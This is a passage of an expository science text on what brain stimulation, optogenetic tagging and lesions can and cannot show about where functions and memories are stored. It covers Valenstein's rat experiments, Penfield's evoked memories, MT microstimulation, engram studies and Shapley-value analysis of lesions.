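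The effect of stimulation also depends on what the animal is looking at. *Multi-area recordings and optogenetics in the awake, behaving marmoset* describes an experiment that used light to activate neurons in V6, another visual area. The light alone did not reliably change how often the marmosets made saccades, but it had a clear effect when a faint visual stimulus appeared at the same time.

### The feeding centre in the hypothalamus

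The lateral hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, is the classic example of a site that researchers named after the first behaviour they evoked from it. Chisholm (1971), in *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat*, traces this to 1943, when Brügger reported that stimulating the region made cats eat. Most of the cats ate inedible things as well as food, and some kept eating for 20 minutes after the current stopped. Psychologists already took eating as a sign of hunger, so most concluded that the current made the animal hungry. Lesions there seriously disrupted eating, and researchers came to call the region a feeding centre.

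Neal Miller and others tested whether stimulation made rats hungry or only made them chew. During stimulation, rats that had eaten their fill pressed a bar for food, as they had learned to do when hungry, so the current did more than make them chew. Mildly thirsty rats left a drinking tube to look for food. Stronger current, like longer food deprivation, made rats eat faster and tolerate higher concentrations of bitter quinine in their milk. Amphetamine, which reduces ordinary hunger, raised the current needed to make them eat. Rats that learned during stimulation which bar produced food also chose the correct bar after 48 hours without food.

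In 1968 Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski electrically stimulated the hypothalamus of rats in a chamber that held food pellets, a water bottle with a metal drinking tube and a wooden wedge. When the current came on, some rats ate, while others drank or gnawed the wood, and each rat was consistent. The experimenters then removed the object a rat had been using and continued with the same current. A rat that had been eating might now drink or gnaw instead. Chisholm writes that they could always shift a rat to one of the other objects, and that the new behaviour was as reliable as the old. The abstract of their paper, *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, states only that a rat "may" come to show an equally consistent alternative.

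If an experimenter had tested one of these rats with only food in the chamber, the site would have looked like a source of hunger. With only water, it could have looked like a source of thirst. The animal's behaviour depends on both the current and what the setting allows it to do, and testing in only one setting cannot separate their effects. Miller's tests showed that evoked eating resembled ordinary feeding in many ways, but not that the site served feeding alone.

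Other observations counted against the idea that each behaviour has its own centre. Valenstein and his co-workers could not predict which behaviour an electrode would evoke from its position within the lateral hypothalamus. When a rat had a working electrode on each side of the brain, both usually evoked the same behaviour. Stimulation could also make rats preen their tails or shuffle their food, so a theory that explained every evoked behaviour by a drive would need a drive for food shuffling. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970), in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, argued that the hypothalamus was much less anatomically specific than researchers commonly assumed.

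In their view, the current brings out whichever response is already strongest in that animal and that setting. Chisholm objected that this is circular if the only way to identify the strongest response is to see which one the current evokes. Strengthening a response in advance also proved hard. Hungry rats that ate during their first stimulation sessions were as likely to become drinkers as eaters, and practice at drinking during stimulation did not determine which behaviour Chisholm's rats went on to show. Once a behaviour had appeared, though, rats that had spent longer with the first object took longer to switch.

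Chisholm suspected that the screening procedure had also influenced the results. Rats that did not respond at first received a 30-second train of stimulation every five minutes for 12 hours overnight. Rats are active at night and would have become hungry and thirsty anyway, so they were probably eating or drinking during many of the trains.

However, the evoked behaviours are not fully interchangeable. In *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, Devor, Wise and colleagues studied 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated. Food suppressed only the evoked eating, and water suppressed only the evoked drinking. The current may have excited separate hunger and thirst circuits whose fibres run close together. It may instead have had a more general rousing effect, since a roused rat could still find food less attractive on a full stomach. Either way, "feeding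 centre" was too narrow a name for a site where the same current could also evoke drinking.

### The same current in waking and sleeping cats

The animal's state can also change what a current evokes. In *The Mysterious Island*, Levichkina, Busygina and colleagues (2021) stimulated the insula in two cats. Many researchers regard the insula as the main cortical area for signals from the internal organs. They passed 15 to 100 microamperes between two electrode tips at most half a millimetre apart. Muscles around the mouth and face contracted briefly when the cats were awake, but these movements gradually disappeared as the cats fell asleep.

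This contrast comes partly from the method, because the experimenters adjusted the current at each site until it caused small movements in the waking cat and none in the sleeping one. Their result shows that a current strong enough to move a waking cat's face can fail to move a sleeping cat's, but it does not show that the insula cannot move the face during sleep.

The effect on the gut is more informative, because Levichkina and colleagues did not choose the current to produce it. Electrodes in the wall of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, detected an effect of insular stimulation only during sleep, although these recordings came mainly from one cat. Signals from the gut to the insula changed too. More insular neurons responded to intestinal stimulation during sleep than during waking, and most of those that responded during waking never responded during sleep. The researchers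 conclude that the insula's working connections change when the animal falls asleep.

If they are right, experiments on waking cats would suggest that the insula moves the mouth, and experiments on sleeping cats that it controls the gut. Whether a region "normally" produces a behaviour would then depend on whether the animal is awake or asleep. The same concern applies to the rats whose jaws opened under anaesthesia. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers found responses to signals from the internal organs across much of the cortex in anaesthetised animals. Later researchers could not find these responses in waking animals and dismissed them as artefacts. Levichkina and colleagues suspect that the responses were real and that anaesthesia had imitated sleep.

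### Predicting a judgement from recordings

In most of these experiments, researchers applied a current and then interpreted its effect. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome instead used recordings to predict what the current would do. They worked in the visual area MT, where, according to Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a weak current can excite a group with similar preferences.

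The monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and judged the overall direction of motion. The experimenters varied the difficulty by changing the percentage of dots that moved the same way. At each site, they first recorded which direction made the neurons fire most and where in the visual field the neurons responded. They placed the dots in that part of the visual field and, on a random half of the trials, stimulated the site with a current of 10 microamperes. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. If MT activity contributes to the judgement, the current should make the monkey report the site's preferred direction more often.

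Stimulation biased the monkeys' choices on easy trials as well as hard ones. Increasing the current to 80 microamperes removed the bias and made the monkeys less accurate, presumably because the stronger current also excited neurons with other preferences. In a related experiment, moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also removed the bias.

Because the direction of the effect was predicted in advance, it is much stronger evidence than an evoked movement. An unexpected flash or a general disturbance of vision might also change a monkey's choices, but neither would shift them towards whichever direction of motion the neurons at each stimulated site prefer. If the bias were unrelated to the neurons' preference, each site would have an even chance of shifting choices in the predicted direction, and ten sites would all do so only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). Krug, Salzman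 and Waddell (2015), in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*, describe such a predictable and repeatable change in judgement as one of the central criteria for assigning neurons to a perceptual process.

The monkeys were probably not just reporting that they had noticed the current, as trained animals do in a detection task. They received juice only for correct answers about the dots, so the bias reduced their rewards. On trials without current, they chose the direction opposite to the site's preferred direction more often than the dots justified, apparently to keep the two answers roughly equal overall. They would have earned more juice by correcting only on trials with current, but they seem to have applied the same correction to every trial, which suggests they could not tell which trials included current.

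In one experiment, monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of moving dots was rotating. The dots on its front and back surfaces moved in opposite directions, so rightward motion at the front meant one rotation and rightward motion at the back meant the other. Stimulating an MT site that preferred rightward motion close to the viewer pushed the monkeys' judgements towards one rotation, and stimulating a site that preferred rightward motion further away pushed them towards the other. A simple bias towards "right" cannot explain both results.

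Recordings from neurons do not always predict the effect of stimulating them. In another study that Cicmil and Krug describe, stimulating MT sites biased judgements of large differences in depth but not of small ones, although some MT neurons were sensitive enough to support the finer judgement. Such failures are probably underreported, since researchers publish fewer negative results.

Stimulating and inactivating the same region can also give conflicting results. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal* (Baba, Nishio and Komatsu, 2021) reports that a current of 35 microamperes in or near a region with gloss-selective neurons made two monkeys judge objects to be glossier. When the researchers silenced the region with muscimol, only one monkey became worse at judging gloss, and only after the first injection. Only 16 of the 270 units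 they recorded were selective for gloss, so they also had few neurons on which to base a prediction. The stimulation shows that activity in this area can influence the judgement, but there is only weak evidence that the monkeys need the area for it.

### A prediction that held in the first test

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, stimulated clusters of neurons that responded to faces while monkeys judged whether noisy images showed a face. Stimulation made the monkeys answer "face" more often, especially at sites more selective for faces. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, tried the same approach in a patch of cortex that responds more to bodies than to faces or objects. They located the patch with brain scans and checked its selectivity with recordings before each session. They expected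 the current to increase "body" answers and have little effect on other judgements.

Two monkeys saw noisy images and looked up to report a four-legged animal or down to report an object. A 150-microampere current increased "animal" answers in both monkeys, in all 31 sessions at the main sites. It had no effect at a site one millimetre away in one monkey.

The current that increased "body" answers also increased "face" answers in both monkeys when the task was to tell faces from objects. When one of the monkeys had to tell houses from objects, the current increased its "house" answers. In all three tasks, the answer that became more frequent was an upward saccade, so the current might have been favouring that movement, or the answer "not an object", instead of bodies.

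Kumar and colleagues therefore gave each category its own target and reduced the current to 50 microamperes. The current made one monkey choose animals less often and houses more often, and had the opposite effect on the other. The electrode was in the right hemisphere of both monkeys, but the animal target was on the right for the first and on the left for the second. The current could therefore have been pushing choices towards the left, the side that the right hemisphere mainly represents. When they swapped the first monkey's targets and retrained it, with the animal target now on the left, the current increased its "animal" answers.

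A leftward bias does not explain all the results either. When the monkeys had to choose between animals and houses, the current at first had no effect in either monkey. After the swap, it increased "animal" answers in both, although the two monkeys' animal targets were still on opposite sides. Kumar and colleagues also tested five sites in one monkey, and only stimulation of the one in the body patch affected its choices between animals and objects. They conclude that the category, the task and the position of the target all contribute to the effect.

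The body patch probably takes part in these judgements, but the current did not simply add a signal that meant "body". Kumar and colleagues discovered this only because they also tested faces and houses, much as Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski learned more about the hypothalamus by offering water and wood. Kumar and colleagues point out that Afraz and colleagues did not test other categories, so the effect of stimulating face-selective sites may be less specific to faces than it appeared. A bias towards one side is unlikely to explain the result, because the face target was on different sides for the two monkeys relative to the stimulated hemisphere.

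The experiments in MT also controlled for bias better than the first test in the body patch. The predicted answer in MT changed with the preferred direction of each site, so a constant bias towards one answer would not have matched the prediction at many sites. In the body patch the prediction was always "animal", so a constant bias towards that answer would have counted as a success.

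## Memories evoked by stimulation and the search for where they are stored

In some human patients, brain stimulation has evoked what sounded like a memory. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield concluded from such reports that the brain keeps a permanent record of experience. He at first placed that record in or just beneath the cortex he was stimulating, but later gave up that location. His is the best-known attempt in neuroscience to infer a storage location from an intervention.

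### Scenes and voices in the operating room

From the 1930s Penfield operated in Montreal on people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. A local anaesthetic numbed the scalp, and the patients stayed awake so they could describe what they felt. Just before a seizure, many of them had an aura, a warning sensation such as a smell, a tingling or sudden fear. W. W. Norton's *STIMULATION OF THE CONSCIOUS HUMAN BRAIN* describes how Penfield stimulated the exposed brain until a patient felt the aura, took that spot to be the source of the seizures, and removed the tissue there unless it lay near a language area.

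During the search Penfield also stimulated a lot of healthy cortex. Patients saw flashes and colours when he stimulated the primary visual area, and heard clicks and buzzes when he stimulated the primary auditory area. Stimulating the temporal lobe, above the ear, sometimes produced whole scenes. One patient saw a man in an office leaning on a desk with a pencil in his hand. Another heard a Beethoven symphony so clearly that the patient accused Penfield of turning on a radio.

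According to Sjöberg's *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (2022), the first case was probably J. V., a 14-year-old girl on whom Penfield operated in 1934. When he stimulated the uppermost fold of her right temporal lobe, she cried out that people were yelling at her for doing something wrong. When he asked about it, she said she could hear her mother and brothers.

Patients seldom reported such experiences. Penfield performed 1,132 operations under local anaesthetic during his career, according to the biographical entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves*. He and Phanor Perot published a final review of the evoked experiences in 1963. Of the 520 patients whose temporal lobe his group had explored, 40 (7.7%) reported them, according to Slovaronline's *cortical probing and hallucinations*.

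Penfield compared the effect of the current to starting "a wire recorder, or a strip of cinematographic film with sound-track". The scenes were vivid, felt familiar and were often trivial. If the brain had kept a memory as trivial as the man with the pencil, it had presumably kept everything.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser disputed each part of this argument in 1967. He pointed out that people often feel that something is familiar when it is not. The images some people see as they fall asleep are just as vivid, but are not accurate recall. Remembering some trivial events does not show that nothing is forgotten. Neisser thought the reports resembled dreams, which the brain puts together from various materials.

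Even if Neisser was wrong on all three points, the reports would not show where the record was. To locate it, Penfield also had to assume that the current had acted on it directly.

### Why the record might not be under the electrode

Some of Penfield's contemporaries objected to this assumption. In the early 1950s, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie studied stimulated patients and assumed that their experiences were stored in the temporal lobe. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch accused him of "the fallacy of simple localization", according to the history *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*.

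By about 1958 Penfield had come to agree that "the record is not in the cortex". He replaced the term "memory cortex" with "interpretive cortex". He now thought that stimulating this area activated a record some distance away, probably in the upper brainstem. In a 1970 lecture, published as *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), he again described an electrode on this cortex as acting "from a distance", this time on what he called the mind's mechanism.

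Penfield also gave up the idea of a complete record. According to Slovaronline, the experiences his patients never reported included eating, feeling pain, weeping and carrying out a skilled task. He accepted that dreams and earlier recall might also alter a memory, but he remained convinced that the scenes came from real experience.

Penfield sometimes removed tissue that he had stimulated. The neuroscientists Larry Squire and Eric Kandel report in their 1999 book *Memory* that this did not erase the memory of the experience evoked there, as it should have if the only copy had been under the electrode. However, the patient had just relived the scene and described it aloud, and could have remembered doing that. Patients also kept the temporal lobe on the other side, which could have held another copy. The finding makes a single record under the electrode less likely, but it cannot show that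 the removed tissue held nothing.

Evidence from the fornix is easier to interpret. The fornix is a bundle of axons that connects other parts of the brain to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form new memories of events. Sjöberg describes a trial in which stimulation in this region evoked apparent memories in 20 of 42 people with Alzheimer's disease. At 7 volts, one patient remembered helping someone find something on his property. At 10 volts, the patient added that it had happened at night, around Halloween. The current probably acted on cells that the fornix connects, since evoked spikes travel both ways along an axon. Nobody thinks the axons themselves store such memories.

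Researchers still disagree about which of these distant cells matter. Pierre Gloor and colleagues held that such experiences occur only if the stimulation or seizure activates limbic structures, which include the hippocampus. But the letter *Experiential phenomenon on cortical stimulation* discusses a report by Moriarity and colleagues in which stimulating the outer temporal cortex evoked "memories" after surgeons had removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on the same side. The hippocampus on the other side could have taken part, so the report does not refute Gloor's view.

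*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026) examined 61 sites in the left temporal cortex of 50 people with epilepsy during a more ordinary memory test, in which they learned and recalled lists of words. Here too, a site's connections predicted how stimulating it affected memory.

### Were the reports memories at all?

Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus questioned the evidence more broadly in *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (1980). Most of the psychologists they had surveyed believed that everything people learn stays in the brain permanently, and Penfield's work was an important reason for this belief. Loftus and Loftus pointed out that very few patients had reported anything like a memory, and argued that even these reports might be reconstructions or inferences. In one of Penfield's cases, a woman heard a mother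 calling her little boy and placed the scene in her own neighbourhood. When he stimulated the same point later, she heard the same voice, but now it seemed to come from a lumber yard, where she said she had not spent much time.

Sjöberg explains how such a false memory could arise. People infer from the qualities of a mental image whether they are remembering or imagining it, because the image does not identify its source. The current in J. V.'s temporal lobe probably spread to the adjacent auditory cortex and produced a meaningless noise. She may have heard the noise as shouting and then, when Penfield questioned her, as the voices of her family.

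The largest review of the evidence partly fits this account. In *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation*, Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2017) reviewed 80 years of published cases, involving about 112 patients, and added their own. Of the stimulations that evoked memories, 94.1% were in the temporal lobe, although surgeons had also stimulated the frontal and parietal lobes. Most of the memories had little detail, and only a few were episodic, or about a particular event. Every report of remembered music or voices followed stimulation close to the primary auditory cortex.

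Curot and colleagues still conclude that stimulation can activate memory in predictable ways, though the results do not support the idea that memory is a detailed, unchanging record. Stimulating the rhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, mostly evoked general knowledge about the patient's own life, and only stimulating the hippocampus evoked episodic memories.

In controlled tests, experimenters know what the patient has seen. In 1982, Fried and colleagues showed patients faces and slanted lines, then asked them to pick out the same ones from several choices. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe during this second stage made patients more likely to "remember" faces or lines they had not seen. Sjöberg argues that evoked memories are also errors because they come from the same regions as these mistakes. That goes too far, because if a region helps people recall real events, disturbing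 it could cause mistakes on one occasion and bring back a real event on another.

In the Alzheimer's disease trial, stimulation evoked apparent memories but did not reliably improve the patients' scores on memory tests. This does not settle whether the memories were real, because stimulation could bring back a real event without helping a patient learn a list of words. The old cases lack an independent record of the events, so nobody can tell how many of those reports were true either.

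Surgeons have not repeated Penfield's observations during awake surgery either. Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020), in *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, found no later surgical publication on memories evoked in this setting. They attribute this mainly to changes in anaesthetics and in the current, shortage of time, and too little questioning of patients afterwards. Drane, Pedersen and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG*, also note that surgeons now apply less current to the cortex. Sjöberg suspects that an interested surgeon's questions helped to create the memories. Less questioning would produce fewer reports whether the questions drew out real memories or suggested false ones.

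### A site that was less active during normal recall

When patients keep electrodes on the brain for weeks, researchers can stimulate a site and later record from it while the patient remembers things normally, which Penfield could not do in the operating room. Jacobs, Lega and Anderson did this with a man in his thirties in *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories* (2012). Stimulating one site on the underside of his left temporal lobe made him suddenly think of his high school, and did so again 14 days later. No other site had this effect. The currents were 4 to 8 milliamperes, far larger than those used for microstimulation in monkeys.

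The researchers then wrote 32 questions, half of them about his school, and asked each one ten times with the current off. They measured rapid electrical activity at each electrode, which rises when nearby neurons fire more. This activity differed significantly between the two kinds of question only at the site where stimulation had evoked the school memories. There it rose after both kinds, but less after questions about school, so the neurons were less active when he remembered school than when he remembered other things.

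Jacobs and colleagues propose that the current suppressed these neurons and so imitated their state during school memories. Penfield had similarly suspected that the current stopped neurons from working normally and so released activity elsewhere. The silence that followed single pulses in the monkeys' motor cortex makes suppression plausible.

The evidence comes from one man, who already knew what stimulation had made him think of. The school questions were all about his own life, whereas most of the others were not. The difference remained when the researchers compared the school questions only with other questions about his life, but there were just five of those other questions. If their explanation is right, however, the usual interpretation of an evoked memory is wrong, because the current produces the memory by making the site quieter rather than more active.

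### Tagging the cells that were active during learning

An electrode excites or silences neurons according to where their cell bodies and axons lie. Krug and colleagues point out that genetic methods can instead select the neurons that were active in a particular situation, even when they are mixed in with others. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues used this in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012). They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, in four steps:

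1. They fed mice food containing the drug doxycycline, which kept the tagging system switched off.
2. They removed the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a chamber. Neurons that are strongly active switch on a gene called c-fos. In these mice, this also made the neurons produce channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when light reaches it.
3. They put the drug back in the food, so that no more cells would be tagged.
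4. They placed the mice in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened, and shone light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre.

The mice froze, as frightened mice do, when the light was on. Three controls showed that this depended on which experience had activated the tagged cells. Mice whose tagged cells contained only a fluorescent protein did not respond, so light alone did not cause the freezing. Mice that had never received a shock did not freeze either, even though the light fired a similar number of cells. In the third control, the researchers gave mice shocks in one chamber but tagged the cells that were active in another. These mice had a fear memory and cells that responded to light, but the light did not make them freeze.

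This goes beyond Penfield's evidence in two ways. The experimenters know what happened to the mouse, so they do not have to trust its report. They can also compare cells in the same small area that were activated by different experiences, whereas Penfield could only compare places.

Reactivating the cells with light does not show whether the mouse uses them when it remembers without light. Denny and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal Memory Traces Are Differentially Modulated by Experience, Time, and Adult Neurogenesis* (2014). More of the tagged cells became active again in mice returned to the chamber where they had received shocks than in mice put in a new chamber. Silencing the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, or in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, prevented the mice from showing the fear memory. The natural activity shows that the cells normally take part in recall, and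 the silencing shows that recall fails without them under these conditions. Reactivation with light shows that their activity can bring out the behaviour, which is the only one of these three kinds of evidence that Penfield had.

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues went on to change what a mouse had learned, in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013). They tagged cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber. The next day they shocked the mice in a second chamber while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. The mice later froze in the first chamber, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third, unfamiliar one. The light was off during these tests, so the first chamber alone was now enough to evoke fear. The tagged cells' activity must have substituted for the first chamber during the shocks. The same procedure failed in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus,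 so reactivating cells that were active in a place does not always create a false memory of it.

### What tagging leaves open

*Searching basic units in memory traces* places Penfield's results and the experiments with light in one line of evidence. It argues that if certain neurons store a memory, activating them should bring out the behaviour that goes with it. This is a fair prediction, but the fornix shows that the reverse does not follow. Neurons that bring out the behaviour when activated may not store the memory, because activating cells that only lead to it would have the same effect.

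The tag marks whole neurons, but most neuroscientists think learning stores memories by changing synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron has thousands of them. The change that linked the chamber to the shock might be at the tagged cells' incoming synapses, at their outgoing ones, or between cells further along. Mayford's objection about the red sports car also applies here, since cells can respond to something they do not store.

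Ryan, Roy and colleagues narrowed the possibilities in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia* (2015). They gave mice shocks, then injected a drug that blocks protein production. The mice later showed little fear in the chamber, and their tagged cells lacked the stronger synapses and extra dendritic spines (small outgrowths that receive signals) that learning normally produces. Yet when light activated the tagged cells, the mice froze. The tagged cells in the dentate gyrus had also kept their preferential connections with tagged cells in CA3. Ryan and colleagues proposed that this pattern of connections may hold the memory, while the stronger synapses help the animal retrieve it.

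The experiment shows that failure to recall a memory does not prove that it is gone. But light makes a tagged cell fire even if the synapses through which the sight and smell of the chamber would normally activate it no longer work. Whatever survived the drug must therefore lie at or beyond the tagged cells' outputs, and part of what the mouse had learned may have been stored in the inputs that the drug weakened.

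*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) complicates the proposal about connections. Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct connections from CA3 to CA1, and found that cells active during learning showed no strong preference for connecting with each other. They did have more output terminals that each contacted several cells, whether or not those cells had been active during learning. Ryan's group had examined an earlier stage of the hippocampal circuit, so both findings may be correct. Still, preferential wiring between tagged cells does not seem to be a general rule for how the hippocampus stores a memory.

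A memory may also be spread across several brain regions. In a 2022 paper, Roy and colleagues mapped regions across the mouse brain that might hold parts of one fear memory. Reactivating tagged cells in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating those in one. The dentate gyrus could hold one part of the memory, or something like an index entry that activates the parts elsewhere.

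An experimenter can get closer to the storage itself by changing synapses instead of making cells fire. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi and colleagues used light to activate axons that carry auditory signals to a rat's amygdala, a region essential for learned fear. They paired the light with shocks until the light alone frightened the rats. A pattern of light pulses that weakens synapses then removed the fear, and one that strengthens them brought it back. This is much closer to a weight edit than Penfield's electrical stimulation was. The result is consistent with those synapses holding the memory, but weakening and restoring a route to a memory stored further along the pathway could have had the same effect.

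## Why losing a function after a lesion does not show where the function was

When a patient or an animal loses an ability after brain damage, the loss does not prove that the damaged part provided the ability, although neurologists have used this inference to map much of the human brain since the nineteenth century. Damage can also disturb healthy circuits elsewhere, and a stroke often destroys tissue that had nothing to do with the lost ability. Conversely, removing the part that normally does a job may have no visible effect if another part can do it. Even opposite deficits in two patients, which neuropsychologists have long valued as evidence for separate components, can arise in a system that has no such components.

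### Learning a skill and performing it

The apparent role of a brain area can depend on whether the experimenter destroys it before or after training. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice, with 700 milliseconds between the presses. The task requires precise timing but little dexterity, and each rat settled into its own sequence of paw movements. After the researchers destroyed the motor cortex of these trained rats, the rats still performed their sequences on the first day of testing. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never acquired such a sequence. Ölveczky (2015), who led the research, compared 11 of these rats with 15 intact ones.

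The later lesions show that the rest of the brain can perform the skill without the motor cortex. The early lesions alone might have led an experimenter to conclude that the motor cortex stores the skill. Kawai and colleagues propose that the motor cortex "tutors" circuits below the cortex while the rat learns. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky had assumed, like nearly all other scientists, that learned movements originate in the motor cortex.

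### A sudden loss disturbs other circuits

Temporary silencing seemed to contradict this result. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected the drug muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats that had mastered the task (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). They injected only the side that controls the paw each rat used most, and estimated that the drug directly affected far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. Yet the rats' paw movements became erratic, and far fewer of their attempts came within 20% of the target interval. After larger injections, two of the rats made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

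According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area permanently with a toxin. Ten days later the rat could still press the lever correctly. It had not performed the task in the meantime, so it could not have relearned the skill through practice. Otchy and colleagues report paw movements under both muscimol and a lesion for one rat, which had received the weakest dose of muscimol. They compare the other four with the rats in the earlier lesion experiments.

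Activating the motor cortex also disrupted the learned sequence. In five more rats, the researchers made neurons there sensitive to light and switched the light on at the first lever press, for either 50 milliseconds or a second. The same light caused no visible movement when the rats were resting.

Otchy and colleagues suspected that a sudden change in the motor cortex disrupts other circuits that receive signals from it. They tested this in zebra finches because the birds' song circuit was already well understood. A cluster of neurons called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which probably controls the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

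In five other birds, muscimol was used to silence Nif. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected closer to HVC did not affect the song.

To find out what happens in the two days after a lesion, the researchers implanted electrodes beforehand, so that they could destroy Nif with a current and immediately record from HVC. They did this on one side of the brain in 11 birds and destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four. In these four, HVC's spontaneous activity (its activity when the bird is not singing) fell sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 63% of the lost activity returned within 3.4 hours and 95% within ten.

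The birds began to sing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of these early songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the song had returned to normal. By the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from its old pattern by no more than the normal drift in the recordings. HVC's activity had changed most in the birds that lost most of Nif, which suggests that the loss of input, not the current itself, caused the change.

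Otchy and colleagues also simulated HVC as a chain of neurons, each of which sets off the next. Without excitation from Nif, many neurons did not reach the threshold for firing, so activity moved along the chain slowly and often stopped partway. The simulated neurons then gradually adjusted their thresholds until they fired at their usual rate, and the chain worked again. The real birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered, though other mechanisms could also explain this recovery. The finch recordings are direct evidence that silencing one area disrupts another, but there were no comparable recordings from the rats, so the evidence in rats is indirect.

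Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour depends on its activity but the circuit supplies no essential information for it. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. A building's power supply is permissive for the computers inside. Cutting it stops every calculation, even though the supply itself calculates nothing. Silencing either kind of circuit can produce the same deficit.

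The results from finches complicate Wurtz's view that lesions of the superior colliculus had smaller effects than muscimol because the brain had time to adjust. They suggest that muscimol may instead have made the area look more important than it was, by disturbing circuits that could have worked without that area. We cannot tell from the size of the deficit which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the mice that showed no fear memory while experimenters silenced tagged cells in the hippocampus.

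Other experiments seem to support a larger role for the cortex. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that mice needed their cortex to start and carry out a learned reach for a food pellet. The experimenters silenced the cortex with light, and the sudden disturbance this caused in other brain areas might have contributed to the failure. The tasks also differed, since the mice had to reach to a precise place, whereas Kawai's rats had to learn an interval. One of Kawai's rats did aim precisely at the lever, and it performed much worse after its lesion.

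To narrow down the circuit behind a learned skill in rats, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, separately silenced the pathways from the motor cortex and the thalamus to the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps control movement. Silencing the pathway from the motor cortex prevented learning but had no effect on a skill the rats had already learned. Silencing the pathway from the thalamus disrupted the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it. A brief disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the deficit, but the deficit still does not show whether the skill is stored in the thalamus, the striatum or the connections between them.

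### Backups hide each other

Suppose either of two parts, A or B, is enough to perform a task. An experimenter who removes only A or only B sees no deficit, because the other part can still perform the task. Testing one part at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but removing both would stop the task.

The table compares this system with two others. In the second, the task needs both parts. In the third, B disrupts the task unless A suppresses it. The first four rows give performance as a percentage.

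| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed | A holds B back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A removed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B removed | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of B | 50 | 50 | −50 |

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here, a part's Shapley value is the average change in performance when that part is put back. The average covers every possible order of putting the parts back one at a time, starting with all of them removed.

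In the first system, whichever part goes back first raises performance from 0 to 100, and the other adds nothing. Each part therefore has a value of 50, although removing either one alone had no effect. In the third system, neither part changes performance if A goes back first. If B goes back first, performance falls from 100 to 0, and A then restores it. The values are 50 for A and −50 for B, which correctly identifies B as harmful.

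However, the first two systems have the same Shapley values even though their parts work together in opposite ways. To tell them apart, the experimenter can take what the two parts contribute together and subtract what each contributes when the other is missing. If either part is enough, the result is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, which indicates redundancy. If both are needed, the result is 100 − 0 − 0 = +100, which indicates that they depend on each other.

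Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a real case of the third system. They used a simulated network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 1,652 for a human player and 148 for random moves. They removed each neuron and each connection in turn, then in many combinations.

Of the connections removed one at a time, the one whose loss did the most damage ran from a neuron back to itself, but removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. When active, this neuron made the network do nothing, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that inhibition, a signal from another neuron activated it too strongly, and the network stopped playing. Also removing the connection that carried this signal restored the network's performance.

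The network's remaining connections could not change, so this improvement could not be recovery, which is how an experimenter might have explained it in an animal. A similar phenomenon in animals is the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit caused by the first. One theory is that the first lesion leaves a competing region too strong, and the second removes this competition.

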